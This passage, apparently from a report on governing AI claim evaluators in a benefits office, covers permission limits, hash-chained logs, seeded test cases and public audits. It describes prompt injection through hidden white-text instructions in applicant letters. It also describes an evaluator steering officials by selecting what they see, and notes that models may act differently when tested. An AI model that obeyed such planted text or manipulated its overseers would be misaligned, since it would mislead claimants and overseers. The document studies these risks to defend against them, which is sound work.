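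Security designs usually block an action when in doubt. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (Goujon, 2026) describes a system that rejects any act that fails a check or exceeds its time budget. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) describes one in which three independent authorities judge each action and the most restrictive verdict applies. Blocking by default makes sense when the action is deleting a file, but in a benefits office the action to block is the refusal of a benefit. If the payments program held back every transfer whenever one of its checks was unavailable, a server fault on payment day could leave thousands of people without their rent, even though no official had decided to refuse them.

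### What the evaluator can touch

Least privilege gives the evaluator a short list of permissions:

- It can read the claim in front of it and the matching wage records, and can't change either.
- It can write a score, a recommendation and up to five discrepancies, each with a link to the record it came from. If the output contains anything else, the system discards it and sends the claim to a person without a score.
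- It has no connection to the payment system, the letter service or the internet.
- It can't write to the files that hold its criteria, its instructions or the threshold. Changing those takes one person from the policy unit and one from the data unit, and creates a new version number.

*Parallax* (2026) takes this approach furthest. It runs the model in a process that has no access to files, networks or tools and can only send proposals to a second process, which checks them and carries out those that pass. *Faramesh* (2026) places the check after the last point at which the model can influence a proposal, so that the proposal doesn't change between approval and execution.

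Goujon adds the rule that information from the software under evaluation may tighten a control but never loosen it. In his example, an AI agent proposes a discount for a customer and reports a score for how well its plan fits the company's goals. A low score lowers the maximum discount, a high one doesn't raise it, and a missing one counts as low. Similarly, if the benefits office's evaluator reports low confidence, the claim can go to a person, but high confidence shouldn't exempt a claim from a check it would otherwise get.

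Goujon's model is conceptual and includes no measurements, but Jing tested a working system on 313 cases. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 98% when the agent could act directly to 8% with all the controls in place. An ordinary operating-system sandbox, which isolates a program from the rest of the computer, accounted for the final drop from 31% to 8%. The controls also blocked 11% of legitimate tasks. That would be a serious problem in a busy office, because staff who can't do their work find ways around the system, as Colorado's did when they entered fictitious data. Jing wrote both the system and the test cases, so an outsider's attacks might succeed more often. The tests also exposed four faults that no design review had caught, which is a good reason to try breaking the limits before relying on them.

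### Who does the deciding in these designs

*From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) states the question behind all these designs: under what conditions may an AI system's proposed action gain the authority to affect an outside system? The designs mostly leave that decision to another program.

| Design | What authorises an action | Notable rule |
|---|---|---|
| Jing | A gate with fixed rules | An approval covers one exact action and works once |
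| *Parallax* | A validator with four levels of checks | The model has no tools of its own |
| *Faramesh* | A fixed-rule check | The check itself changes nothing |
| Goujon | A rule engine, with separate components to issue and verify a permit | Nobody holds two of the signing keys |
| Kaul and colleagues | Three authorities, whose verdicts an engine combines | An approval can't widen a permission |
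| Seck | Software, or a person if the software asks for one | The level of review can go up but not down |

A rule-checking program can confirm that a reduction is below the legal maximum, but it can't establish whether the cook is entitled to housing support when two months' wages arrived in one month. These designs mainly protect computer systems from an unreliable agent, so a public body that adopts one has to add an official who decides on the proposal before it reaches the gate. The gate can then check that the right official decided.

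Splitting up the checks also creates a risk. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) warns that several checks can each approve an action that violates the rules as a whole, because each uses only part of the context. For example, the checks may confirm that the official's login is valid, the reduction is lawful and the letter has gone out, but miss a challenge because the appeals team records it in a separate database that the payments program never consults. The paper proposes that a single component with the full context decide whether to allow the action, and that several others enforce the decision. For the benefits office, this means keeping every claim's state in one case system, which then needs a good backup.

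### A log that reveals tampering

A hash function turns any text into a short string, and changing one character of the text produces a completely different string. In a *tamper-evident log*, each entry includes the hash of the one before. Seck's version uses a standard function called SHA-256:

hₙ = SHA-256(hₙ₋₁ ‖ cₙ)

Here cₙ is the content of entry n, hₙ₋₁ is the previous entry's hash, and ‖ means joining the two together.

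Say entry 500 records the cook's score as 0.81 and entry 501 records the investigator's decision. If someone later changes the score to 0.18, the hash of entry 500 no longer matches the one stored in entry 501. To hide the change, they would have to recalculate the hashes stored in entry 501 and every later entry. Someone with full control of the log could do that quickly, so the office should send the latest hash every evening to a body it doesn't control, such as the national audit office. A rewritten log would no longer match the hashes held there.

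Goujon also gives the keys for signing rules, signing decisions, issuing permits and sealing the log to different holders, because someone who could both sign rules and seal the log could authorise an act and then erase the record of it. The system writes each log entry before the act takes place, and if the write fails, the act doesn't happen. A benefits office would want a backup log for payments, so that a full disk doesn't stop someone from receiving their rent money.

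A hash chain can't reveal that a record is missing if the record was never added to it. When Jing had two programs write to a log at the same time, nearly 10% of the records disappeared without an error message, and with eight programs, 31% did. The office can find these losses by comparing the log with its bank records and outgoing post, because every payment, stopped payment and letter should have a matching entry.

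Each log entry has to show which versions of the model, criteria and threshold applied. Kaul and colleagues propose signed receipts that tie each action to the rules in force, so that an outsider can rerun the check later. For a human review, the log should also record when the investigator opened the file, her provisional outcome and her final one. Managers could use those details to punish staff for overrides, so it is safer to give the details to auditors and keep them out of staff appraisals. Claimants' personal data should be stored outside the chain, with only its hash inside, because deleting an old entry would otherwise break every link after it.

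### Choosing what the official sees

An evaluator can stay within all these permissions and still steer the result, as the agent in Anthropic's trial steered the analysts. For example, it could list the cook's €1,600 gap in March and leave out the missing wages in February.

de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz (2026), in *Towards Selection as Power*, call this *selection power*: the capacity to influence an outcome by shaping which options exist, which of them people see, and how each one looks. The two researchers, who work at the bank Santander, argue that a system can pass every check on its actions and logs while steering outcomes this way. Their design takes most of the selecting away from the AI:

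1. A simple program with no goals of its own draws up more options than anyone needs.
2. The AI scores the options and writes reasons, but can't add or remove any.
3. A fixed procedure drops options that break the rules, evens out extreme scores, keeps a mix of types and makes the final choice partly by lottery. A separate service fixes the random numbers before the scoring and reveals them afterwards, so the AI can't adapt its scores to them.
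4. A last check requires arguments for and against each option, and shuffles the order.

They tested this on 15 tasks in three financial settings, with an AI that tried to get its preferred options through. With every safeguard switched on, 45% of the attacks still succeeded. Manipulating the order did not work in any version. On average, slanting the reasons worked 30% of the time and exaggerating the scores worked 83% of the time. These averages include two versions so strict that they let nothing through.

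The paper's definition of the problem is more useful than its results. The paper concludes that the design stops an AI from guaranteeing its preferred outcome, but the evidence is thin. By the paper's own measure, one option remained heavily favoured even with all the safeguards on, and removing them one at a time changed little. The researchers didn't test an ordinary system without safeguards, so the results don't show how much the whole design helped. They also used a small, fixed pool of options and no human decision-makers, and ran most combinations only a few times.

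A benefits office can adopt the first step fairly easily. The case system should assemble the file instead of the evaluator, and always include a full year of wages, earlier claims and the claimant's own explanation. It should list every lawful outcome in the same order each time. The evaluator can add the discrepancies it finds but can't hide anything in the file, and the log records what was on the investigator's screen. The lottery doesn't suit benefits that people are legally entitled to, but a research funder could shuffle applications before its panel reads them.

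Even if the software shows everything, someone still has to choose what goes on the first page, because an investigator with 40 minutes won't read a 200-page file. The policy unit can make that choice once, in public, for every claim.

### Text that manipulates the evaluator

A language model receives its instructions and the applicant's documents as one stream of text, and can't reliably tell them apart. An applicant can exploit this with *prompt injection*. For example, a cover letter could include a sentence telling the model to rate the claim as low-risk. The sentence might be in white type that no official would notice. Goujon mentions a related attack on an AI office assistant, in which a single email could make the assistant disclose data without anyone clicking anything.

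Limited permissions contain the damage, because an evaluator without a payment key can't pay anyone. But in the benefits office, nobody checks a claim with a low score, so a fraudster may only need to change the score. Neither Kaul and colleagues nor Jing protects the evaluation itself. Kaul and colleagues exclude prompt injection from what their design defends against, and Jing's main tests start after the model has proposed an action.

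The most dependable defence is to keep free text away from the scoring model. Clark and Wilson required any program that accepts outside data to either turn it into a valid record or reject it. One program could read the cook's payslips and output only an employer, a month and an amount. A sentence hidden in a payslip would then not reach the scoring model, because the output would have no field for it. The program might still misread the amount, so the office should compare it with the employer's return. The cook's letter would go straight to the investigator. But the scoring model can't take such letters into account, so it will flag some claims that the claimant has already explained.

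Jing surveys several defences for evaluators that have to read prose, such as research proposals. In one, a model that sees only trusted instructions controls the work, while a second model that cannot take actions reads the untrusted text. Another, called Task Shield, checks whether each instruction serves the user's goal. On a standard test, it cut the rate of successful attacks to about 2% and scored about 70% for useful work. Goujon expects that no single countermeasure will be enough.

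Scanning documents for suspicious phrases also helps, but the evidence is weak. One of Seck's 11 cases contained text planted to force an approval. His system, which scans for such text, correctly upheld the insurer's refusal and held the case for a person to review, while a simpler system overturned the refusal. But the simpler system overturned refusals in nine of the 11 cases, so the planted text may not have affected its decision.

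Random checks are a weaker safeguard here than they look. If 300 claimants copied the same paragraph from a website and all got low scores, a random sample of 1,000 of the 95,000 unflagged claims would include only about three of them. Searching all the claims for identical passages would find the group much faster.

Someone other than the applicant may have planted the text. It could be in a template the cook downloaded, or in a letter from a landlord who wants the claim to fail. When the system finds hidden text, it should therefore remove the score and show the text to an investigator, who can ask the applicant about it.

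## Testing whether the limits hold in operation

A benefits office should try to break its own limits before launch, as Jing did, but one round of tests isn't enough. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that nobody can list in advance everything an AI agent might do, and that thorough tests of long chains of actions cost more than most organisations can afford. An evaluator with few permissions is easier to test than an agent, but the investigators who use it get tired, get used to the software and change jobs. The office therefore needs tests it can repeat while the system is running.

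It should start with permissions. If the software can stop a payment by itself, it hardly matters how carefully investigators review claims.

### Attempting forbidden actions

A tester logs in as each program and each kind of official, and tries to do what that login shouldn't allow. The office's case system has seven states, so there are 42 possible moves between them. The system permits nine, including the two extra ones for grants. With eight kinds of login, there are 336 combinations of login and move, and a script can try them all overnight on a copy of the system. The tester also tries to use an approval twice, change an amount after approval, hear a challenge to her own decision, and edit the file that holds the threshold.

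The case system applies fixed rules, so trying the same forbidden action 300 times shows little more than trying it once. The tests should instead cover every combination. Even then, the results apply only to the test copy. On the live system, someone may have given an engineer extra access during an emergency and forgotten to remove it, so the office should also compare the live permissions with the approved list.

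**Matching decisions to people.** Each month, the office lists everyone whose payment stopped, fell or never began, and looks for a decision that a named official recorded before that happened. It should start from the bank records, because the log may be incomplete. Software can check every case, so the office doesn't need to sample. Suppose 1,010 people lost money and 1,003 have a matching decision. The other seven cases may have innocent explanations, such as a claimant's death, but someone has to find the explanation for each.

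A perfect match still can't show that an official read the file or was even present, since a script could be using her password. Forty refusals from one login in two minutes would be a strong sign of a script.

The benefits office also needs to practise shutting down the software so that it knows how quickly it can. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident, disclosed by OpenAI, in which a monitoring system flagged an AI agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. Stopping the run took another two and a half hours. The paper proposes measuring the time from the action to the flag, from the flag to the review, and from the review to the remedy. In a drill, the office could stop the payment on an invented claim and time all three intervals. The third interval should end when the claimant would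 have received the money.

### What a clean test proves

For some limits, the same test doesn't give the same result every time. A hidden instruction in a cover letter may work on a language model once and fail the next time, so the office has to estimate how often it succeeds.

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no successes in *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest value of *p* that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result:

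(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

By the *rule of three*, after 300 attempts without a violation, the office can be 95% confident that the true violation rate is below about 1%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates the exact number of attempts needed for 1% as 299. After 3,000 attempts without a violation, the upper bound is about 0.1%, which would still allow 100 violations in 100,000 claims.

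*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to medical evidence, recommends the rule for samples above 30 and advises asking how thoroughly anyone looked for harm. A test that can't detect violations will find none even when they occur, so the office can plant a violation and see whether the test detects it.

The attempts must also be roughly independent. If a tester makes 300 letters by changing the names in ten templates, she may have run closer to ten tests than 300. Ten tests with no successful attempts are compatible with a success rate of up to 26%.

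The rule fails against someone who adapts. Suppose one wording in 10,000 gets past the evaluator. A tester who tries 300 wordings will almost certainly miss it, but a fraudster can keep trying until one works, then post it online and reuse it with a 100% success rate. Staff adapt too, for example by sharing a login in the busiest week of the year. Kaur notes that some AI models can also behave differently when they detect a test. In all these cases, 3/*n* describes the attempts in the test but is not a reliable guide to later ones.

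Skilled attackers provide better evidence than a larger number of random attempts. In one of Kaur's illustrations, an attack campaign would break an unsafe system 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time, so a failed campaign is nine times as likely with the safe system. A passive test would need about 4,400 attempts without harm to provide equally strong evidence, if harm occurs once in 1,000 attempts on the unsafe system and half as often on the safe one. The office rarely knows such percentages for its own testers, but the reasoning supports paying a few capable outsiders to try to break in. They should know how the system works, since a determined insider would.

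### Why an override rate proves little

Once the permissions hold, the office has to find out whether its investigators are using their power to decide. It can't tell from how often they override the software alone, because very different reviewers can have the same override rate.

Suppose the office buys a much better model, which makes 50 wrong recommendations in 1,000 cases. A careful reviewer overrides 40 of the wrong ones and 10 of the right ones. Another reviewer overrides one case in 20 at random.

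| | Careful reviewer | Random reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations overridden, out of 50 | 40 | 2.5 on average |
| Right recommendations overridden, out of 950 | 10 | 47.5 on average |
| Override rate | 5% | 5% |
| Wrong decisions that remain | 20 | 95 |

The random reviewer leaves almost twice as many wrong decisions as the software would have made alone. A manager who looked only at override rates would think the two were equally good.

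An extreme override rate can still be a useful warning. With the office's current model, 84% of recommended refusals are mistaken, so an investigator who overrides only 5% of them must be refusing many people who qualify. To learn more, the office needs cases where it already knows the right answer.

### Seeded cases

A *seeded case* is a test case whose recommendation is known to be wrong, placed among real ones to see whether reviewers catch it. Pistillo and colleagues cite two US precedents. Airport security inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real baggage, and clinical laboratories must process samples with known but undisclosed results. Pistillo and colleagues want AI companies to report how often staff override deliberately flawed proposals from AI agents. They write that no company has published a comparable test of the people who review what its automated monitors flag.

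*Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) proposes a method for testing AI judgment in science, and an office can use the same steps. A tester establishes the right answer independently, keeps a verified copy, and then introduces a single error. In the benefits office, she could take an old claim, change the names, and have two experienced officials separately confirm that the claimant qualified. She would then move February's wages into March so that the software recommends refusal. Because she introduced only one error, she would know exactly what an investigator should notice. She would also have to prepare payslips and answer questions as the claimant and the employer, or a good investigator would realize it was a test.

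Suppose investigators catch 52 of 80 seeded cases, or 65%. The margin of error is about twice the standard error:

2 × √(0.65 × 0.35 / 80) ≈ 0.11

The true rate is probably between about 55% and 75%. If investigators caught the same share of the 4,200 mistaken refusals the software recommends each year, between about 1,050 and 1,900 people would still lose money they were owed.

However, an investigator who granted every claim would catch all 80 wrong recommendations. The office therefore also needs test claims that it should refuse, with correct recommendations, so it can measure how often investigators wrongly grant them. With 80 claims of each kind, at 40 minutes per claim, the test takes about 107 hours of staff time.

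Airports have found it difficult to make test cases believable. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 professional screeners rate 600 test images from a European airport. Screeners at that airport caught 88% of such images. The raters judged that 34% of the images had visible flaws or showed unrealistic scenarios, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for loose items in trays but only 8% for bags. A screener who spots a badly placed gun passes the test but hasn't shown that he would find a well-hidden one. The benefits office could ask investigators afterwards which claims they thought were tests, and count the recognised ones separately.

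The share of wrong recommendations also matters, because people miss far more targets when targets are rare. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence of this among trained radiologists and airport screeners. The better model gets 5% of its recommendations wrong. Adding 80 seeded errors to 1,000 cases would raise that share to 12%, and the extra practice could make reviewers look more alert than they usually are. Spreading the 80 errors over 10,000 cases would raise it only to about 5.8%.

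Airports partly want this effect, because test images keep screeners alert and give them feedback. An office can use seeded cases for the same purpose, but should expect performance to fall if it stops using them. Pistillo and colleagues also warn that such tests probably overstate real detection, since people behave differently when they suspect a test. A poor result on seeded cases is therefore more informative than a good one.

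According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), catching errors depends on whether the errors are detectable, whether reviewers can identify them, and whether the available interventions work. A low score may therefore reflect a missing wage record or a broken override button. To find out why reviewers miss errors, *Known Good, Known Bad* suggests comparing how they perform under ordinary conditions with how they perform when they know they are looking for errors. If they catch 65% normally and 90% when told to search, they can recognise the errors but usually don't look hard enough, perhaps because they lack time. If they catch 65% either way, they probably need better evidence or training.

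Seeded cases are a poor way to rank staff. With two investigators, each would see only 40 of the 80 cases, giving each score a margin of error of about 15 points. European airports make screeners retrain and pass a test if their score falls too low, but a benefits office would need many more cases per person to do this fairly.

### Review times and written reasons

The case system already records how long each review takes. A very short time can prove that a review was inadequate, since nobody can compare a year of wages with a year of declarations in 90 seconds. A long time is much weaker evidence that the review was adequate, because the investigator may have left the file open while doing something else. The office should look at the share of refusals that took under five minutes, because an average could hide these short reviews.

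Written reasons have a similar weakness. If forty refusals contain the same paragraph, something is wrong, but a well-written reason may have come from the software, as many did in Anthropic's trial. Auditors can learn more by checking whether the reasons mention a relevant fact missing from the software's output, such as an employer's explanation on the phone. They can then confirm that the call took place.

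### Withholding the recommendation at random

Investigators who catch most seeded errors may still refuse more people because of the software. To measure this, the office hides the recommendation for a random half of the flagged claims and compares the refusal rates of the two halves. The software still records the hidden recommendations, so the office can compare similar claims in the two groups.

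This comparison adds to the provisional outcomes that investigators record before they see a recommendation, because an investigator who knows that one is coming may guess it and refuse the claim in advance. She has less reason to do so in the group where the recommendation never appears. But she still knows that the office flagged the claim, so the comparison can't measure the effect of the flag itself. To measure that, the office would have to mix unflagged claims into the queue.

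Suppose investigators refuse 20% of flagged claims without the recommendation, and the office wants to know whether showing it raises this to 30%. The number of claims it needs in each group is:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.7) / (0.3 − 0.2)² ≈ 290

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the office an 80% chance of detecting a rise of this size. The office flags about 100 claims a week, so collecting 580 takes about six weeks. Smaller effects take much longer to detect. A rise from 20% to 25% would need about 1,090 claims in each group, and a rise to 22% would need about 6,500, which would take more than two years to collect. Even the rise to 22% would mean 100 more refusals every year, so an office that finds "no significant difference" should also state how large a difference it could have missed. If it wants separate results for people with regular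 and irregular wages, it needs enough claims from each.

Courts have run trials like this on pretrial risk scores. In the Wisconsin trial that Imai and colleagues analysed, a clerk numbered cases as they arrived, and the judge received the score only if the number was even. Prosecutors couldn't steer a case into either group, because nobody but the clerk knew the next number. The judge released people without cash bail in 705 of the 943 cases where the judge had no score and 705 of the 948 where the judge had one. The results can't rule out a change in the release rate of about four percentage points in either direction.

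*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a larger trial in Utah. This trial is closer to a benefits office because judges decided from paper files with no hearing. Each person, rather than each case, was assigned to a group, so someone arrested twice stayed in the same group. The analysis covers 9,855 first arrests. The counts in the paper imply that judges released about 18% of people without cash bail when they didn't see the score, and about 24% when they did. The tool recommended release more often than the judges granted it, so showing them the score seems to have moved them towards the tool's recommendations.

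A difference like this shows that the recommendation influenced decisions, but not whether it improved them. Improvement is hard to establish in bail cases because nobody can observe what a jailed person would have done if released. A benefits office can check more easily by having experienced officials who haven't seen the recommendation investigate a sample of refusals from both groups and count how many of those applicants qualified.

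### When people get used to the software

An investigator may treat recommendations differently if she sees them on only half her claims rather than all of them. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) models several ways this could happen. A judge who sees few scores may ignore them all to stay consistent. One who sees too many high-risk scores may run out of capacity to act on them, and one who has seen many errors may stop trusting the tool. The share of cases that show a score, the threshold and the model's accuracy can therefore all affect a trial's result. The benefits office might find that recommendations have little influence on investigators in its six-week test, but much more after a year of showing every recommendation.

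Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials of such tools dealt with changing behaviour. They recommend randomising the people who decide instead of the cases. Some always see the software's advice, some never do, some start at different dates, and others stop at different dates. Suppose a group of benefits offices ran this trial and measured accuracy in the sixth month:

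| Investigators | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Have never seen the recommendations | 80% |
| See them for the first time in month six | 84% |
| Have seen them since month one | 78% |
| Saw them until month five, then lost them | 76% |

The *immediate effect* is the change when someone first gets the advice, here a gain of four points. The *habituation effect* is the difference between long-term and first-time users, here a loss of six points. These add up to the overall effect, a loss of two points. Evaluators who measured only first use would have seen the gain and recommended the software. The *skilling effect* is the difference between people who have lost the advice and people who never had it. Here it is a loss of four points, which suggests that investigators have become worse at working alone.

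These figures wouldn't show why performance declined. Investigators might have started following the software without thinking, or ignoring it even when it was right, so Wang and Baiocchi also recommend interviews.

The drawback is that this design needs many decision-makers. A trial with five periods needs at least ten to fill every group, and Wang and Baiocchi's illustration uses 20, but the benefits office has only two investigators. It could join a trial with other offices. It could also randomise by claim and repeat the test after six months, though the result may understate the influence of constant use.

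### Limits on testing with real people

The office can use invented claims to test whether investigators catch errors in recommendations, and it can withhold recommendations on real claims to test how much they influence investigators. It must never attach a deliberately false recommendation to a real person's claim.

Varying the score is acceptable only if the office has no good reason to think one version is worse. Lee and colleagues met this condition with their two admissions models, and an ethics board approved the study. They acknowledge that an applicant who got the less favourable score bore a real consequence. A benefits office could also compare two equally accurate models, but it shouldn't keep using an old model for half its claimants once it knows a new one is better.

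Withholding a recommendation is easy to defend in the benefits office, where most recommended refusals are mistaken. In child protection, withholding a warning could leave a child in danger, so an agency would do better to test on closed cases first.

The office can also reduce the harm from its trial by continuing people's payments until their cases are decided and correcting mistakes afterwards. If investigators refuse 87 of the 290 people whose recommendations they saw and 58 of the 290 whose recommendations they didn't see, the office should reopen all 87 refusals, which takes 174 hours at two hours each. It can't reopen only the 29 extra refusals, because nobody can tell which refusals the recommendations caused.

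Staff are subjects of these tests too. The office should tell investigators that it uses seeded cases and random withholding, but not which claims are involved. Most benefits offices don't have an ethics board, but they could ask a university's board or an independent panel to review the plan before testing starts.

### Why a model's reasons aren't proof

Many evaluators give a reason with each score, but reading those reasons is not a reliable way to check whether the software works properly, because the reason is a separate output. In some systems, a statistical model calculates the score and a language model then writes an explanation from the score and the file, without access to the calculation. When one language model produces both, it has learned to write plausible explanations, which may not describe what produced the score. People's explanations have the same problem, as the estate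 agents who denied relying on the asking price showed.

The office can test the software's stated reason for a score by changing one fact at a time in a copy of the claim. Suppose the software gives the cook a score of 0.81 and cites the €1,600 gap in March. A tester removes the gap. If the score drops only to 0.79, the gap probably had little effect on it. She then restores the gap and changes the occupation from cook to office clerk. If the score falls to 0.35, the occupation had a large effect, even though the software didn't cite it.

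This test isn't conclusive either. If two facts are each enough to produce a high score, removing one will leave the score high, even if the model used it. Some changes also create unlikely claims, such as one from an office clerk with a restaurant's payroll records. Repeating the test on a few hundred past claims better shows which facts generally affect the model's scores. Whatever the result, a refusal letter should rest on facts the investigator has checked, and never on the model's explanation of its score.

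### Results that should stop the system

The office should decide what counts as failure before it sees any results, because a manager who has just paid for a model will find reasons to accept a disappointing score. No law sets exact limits for these tests, but reasonable ones might be:

| Result | Response |
|---|---|
| A payment stops or falls with no human decision behind it | Disconnect the software that caused it the same day, restore the money, and look for other cases |
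| A forbidden action succeeds in a test | Block it before processing more claims, and search the records for earlier uses |
| Investigators clearly catch fewer than 80% of seeded errors | Hide the recommendations and redesign the review |
| Showing the recommendation increases wrongful refusals | Stop showing it, and reopen the refusals |
| The office can't match its records or complete a test | Treat this as a failure until someone explains it |

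"Clearly" means that the whole margin of error lies below the limit. At 52 out of 80, the top of the range is about 75%, so the office has failed. At 60 out of 80, the range runs from about 65% to 85%, so the office needs more cases to tell whether it has failed. The 80% limit is a choice about how many mistaken refusals the public should tolerate, and the policy unit should have to defend it.

A single unauthorised stop justifies a shutdown because it shows that there is a way around the limits, which software can use thousands of times. Missing one seeded case isn't enough to justify a shutdown, since even good investigators make mistakes. The office also needs a way to keep working after a shutdown. It can pay claims as usual, choose some at random for checks, and let investigators decide those without a recommendation.

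### When to test again

The permission script should run after every change to the software, the model or anyone's access, and at least once a week. A large office can match payments to decisions daily. A few seeded cases can run throughout the year, and a full set of 80 wrong and 80 right recommendations can run in the first month after a model update.

A new model needs testing even when it is better than the old one. *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* describes an experiment in which people searched for target letters in images while mock software drew boxes around likely ones. As the software became more accurate, people did better overall, but they also more often accepted boxes around the wrong letter. An investigator who has learned to distrust the old model may likewise be less careful with the new one. A new model with similar accuracy needs testing too,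 since Lee and colleagues' two models disagreed about most applicants.

The office could keep measuring the recommendation's influence indefinitely by hiding it on a random tenth of flagged claims, which is 500 of the 5,000 flagged each year. Comparing these with the other 4,500 would usually reveal a change of about five percentage points within a year. After a major update to the model, the office should go back to hiding the recommendation on half of flagged claims for six weeks, and do so again six months later to see whether investigators have got used to the new model.

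A supplier may also change a model without telling the office. The contract should require notice, but the office can check for itself by running the same 500 past claims through the software every week. If any recommendations change and the office hasn't approved an update, it should stop using the software's recommendations until the supplier explains the change.

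## Auditing by regulators, audit offices and the public

A benefits office that runs all these tests still chooses which results to publish. If its investigators caught only 52 of 80 seeded errors, the manager who bought the model would have a reason to withhold that result, so people outside the office also need a way to check. A data protection regulator can order changes and impose fines. A national audit office usually can't do either, but it can demand government records and report to parliament. Journalists, campaigners and claimants depend largely on what the office discloses.

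### What an outside auditor needs

A system is *auditable* if an independent person can evaluate it methodically against standards set beforehand. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) distinguishes auditability from transparency, which is the availability of information about a system, and from explainability, which is people's ability to understand how it works. The cook's refusal letter could give a clear reason, but no auditor could check whether that reason was true if the office had deleted its logs. A model that nobody can explain can still be auditable if the office keeps good records and lets outsiders test the model.

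| What the auditor gets | What the auditor can check |
|---|---|
| The log, bank records and outgoing letters | Whether any payment stopped without an official's decision |
| Every version of the model, its instructions, the criteria and the threshold, with dates | Which rules applied to a claim on the day the software scored it |
| Scores for all claims, including unflagged ones | Who the software flags, and what it misses |
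| Review times, provisional and final outcomes, workloads and staff targets | Whether investigators could decide, and did |
| Challenges and their results | Whether the office corrects the causes of its mistakes |
| A working copy of the system | Whether the software does what the documents describe |

With a working copy of the model, the auditor can resubmit the cook's claim to the version that scored it in March. If the new score isn't 0.81, either the log or the record of versions is probably wrong. The auditor should also use the bank records to choose which claims to examine, because an office that chooses the files can leave out the embarrassing ones.

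A supplier may hold much of this evidence. The *Framework for the assessment of responsible AI*, a list of questions used by Norway's audit office, Riksrevisjonen, therefore covers whether the contract provides for logging, backups, access control and change management. A public office that leaves these out of the contract may later have to pay the supplier for its own records.

### The order of an audit

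The audit offices of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the UK published joint guidance on machine learning in 2020 and updated it in 2023. They drew on academic research, pilot audits of AI and earlier audits of ordinary software projects, according to the German audit office's summary, the Bundesrechnungshof's *White Paper on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*.

An audit can start with questions that need no technical knowledge. Beckstrom, the chief data scientist at Norway's audit office, suggests in *Auditing Machine Learning Algorithms* asking whether the agency has a clear goal for the system and whether anyone can maintain the model after the consultants leave. Auditors then examine the data, how the model was developed and how it treats different groups.

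A common mistake is testing a model on the same cases it learned from. The benefits office's model might catch 70% of the wrong claims in its training data but only 40% of new ones, and a supplier could quote the 70%. The National Audit Office's *How to audit artificial intelligence models* adds that developers often focus on improving a numerical score and neglect legal compliance, transparency and fairness. It recommends that auditors understand the principles of machine learning, read common programming languages and know the basics of cloud computing.

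The Netherlands Court of Audit, which is an audit office and not a court of law, has its own framework from 2021. It covers simple rules as well as machine learning, and groups its requirements under governance, privacy, data and models, and IT controls. Two of the court's staff, van Noordt and Meijer-van Leijsen, in *Experiences on Auditing Algorithms and Artificial Intelligence in the Dutch Government*, describe how auditors reach a verdict. In the benefits office, it could work like this:

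1. The auditors use documents and interviews to judge whether each control is effective, partly effective or ineffective. One control is meant to stop engineers from recording decisions, but the auditors find three engineers who can, so they judge it ineffective.
2. They rate the remaining risk. An ineffective control normally means a high risk, but the office matches every payment to a named official's decision each month, so they might lower the rating to medium.
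3. They conclude whether the system meets the framework's requirements.
4. If it doesn't, they decide how serious a criticism to make of the responsible minister.

Norway's office instead scores each requirement 0, 0.5 or 1 and calculates the percentage met under each principle, such as privacy or security. With this method, a good average can hide a disastrous failure. If the benefits office fully met 19 of 20 security requirements, it would score 95%, even if the one it failed was meant to keep the evaluator out of the payment system. The Dutch method is better here because one ineffective control can determine the result.

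Riksrevisjonen's list covers whether people can demand human intervention and contest a decision, but not how often officials depart from the software's recommendations, how long they have for each case or what happens to them if they disagree. An office whose investigators signed every recommended refusal could therefore do well on it. To find out whether officials really decide, an auditor also has to collect the reviewer data in the table and repeat some of the agency's own tests with seeded cases and hidden recommendations.

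### What Dutch auditors have found

In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit applied its framework to nine government algorithms. *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) reports that only three met all the basic requirements. The other six exposed the government to risks including bias, data leaks, unauthorised access and poor control over the algorithms' performance. Unauthorised access would be a particular danger for the benefits office, which can't promise that the right people set the threshold if it doesn't know who can change it.

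Two years later, the court asked 70 organisations in central government for a list of their AI systems. They reported 433, of which 167 were still experiments. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *AI deployed chiefly to increase efficiency of internal processes* (2024) reports that for 35% of the systems in use, the organisations didn't know whether the system was meeting expectations, sometimes because nobody had set a goal in advance. They hadn't weighed the opportunities against the risks for more than half of their systems. These figures are mostly self-reported, though the court also interviewed 11 of the organisations in depth, according to slides published by eu-LISA (2024), an EU agency for large IT systems.

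The court has also included algorithms in its annual audits since 2022. The latest, published in May 2026, cover a police system and the risk profiles that customs officers use.

**The police system**, iTrechter, uses number-plate cameras to compare passing cars with profiles of criminal behaviour. Officers decide which matches to follow up. *Verantwoordingsonderzoek JenV*, by the Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer), examined its use by a motorway police team. The auditors checked 48 risks and found that the police controlled most of them at least partly. For example, a public prosecutor has to approve each profile, and no profile may run for longer than a year. But the police had never carried out the legally required privacy assessment, and they had been planning to replace the ageing software for five years.

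The motorway team also doesn't record what its hits lead to, so nobody can say how many hits officers follow up or how many of those turn up anything. If officers followed up 95% of hits, the software would largely determine whom they check, whereas at 5% the officers' own judgment would. Without these figures, the police can describe the officers' freedom to choose but can't show how they use it.

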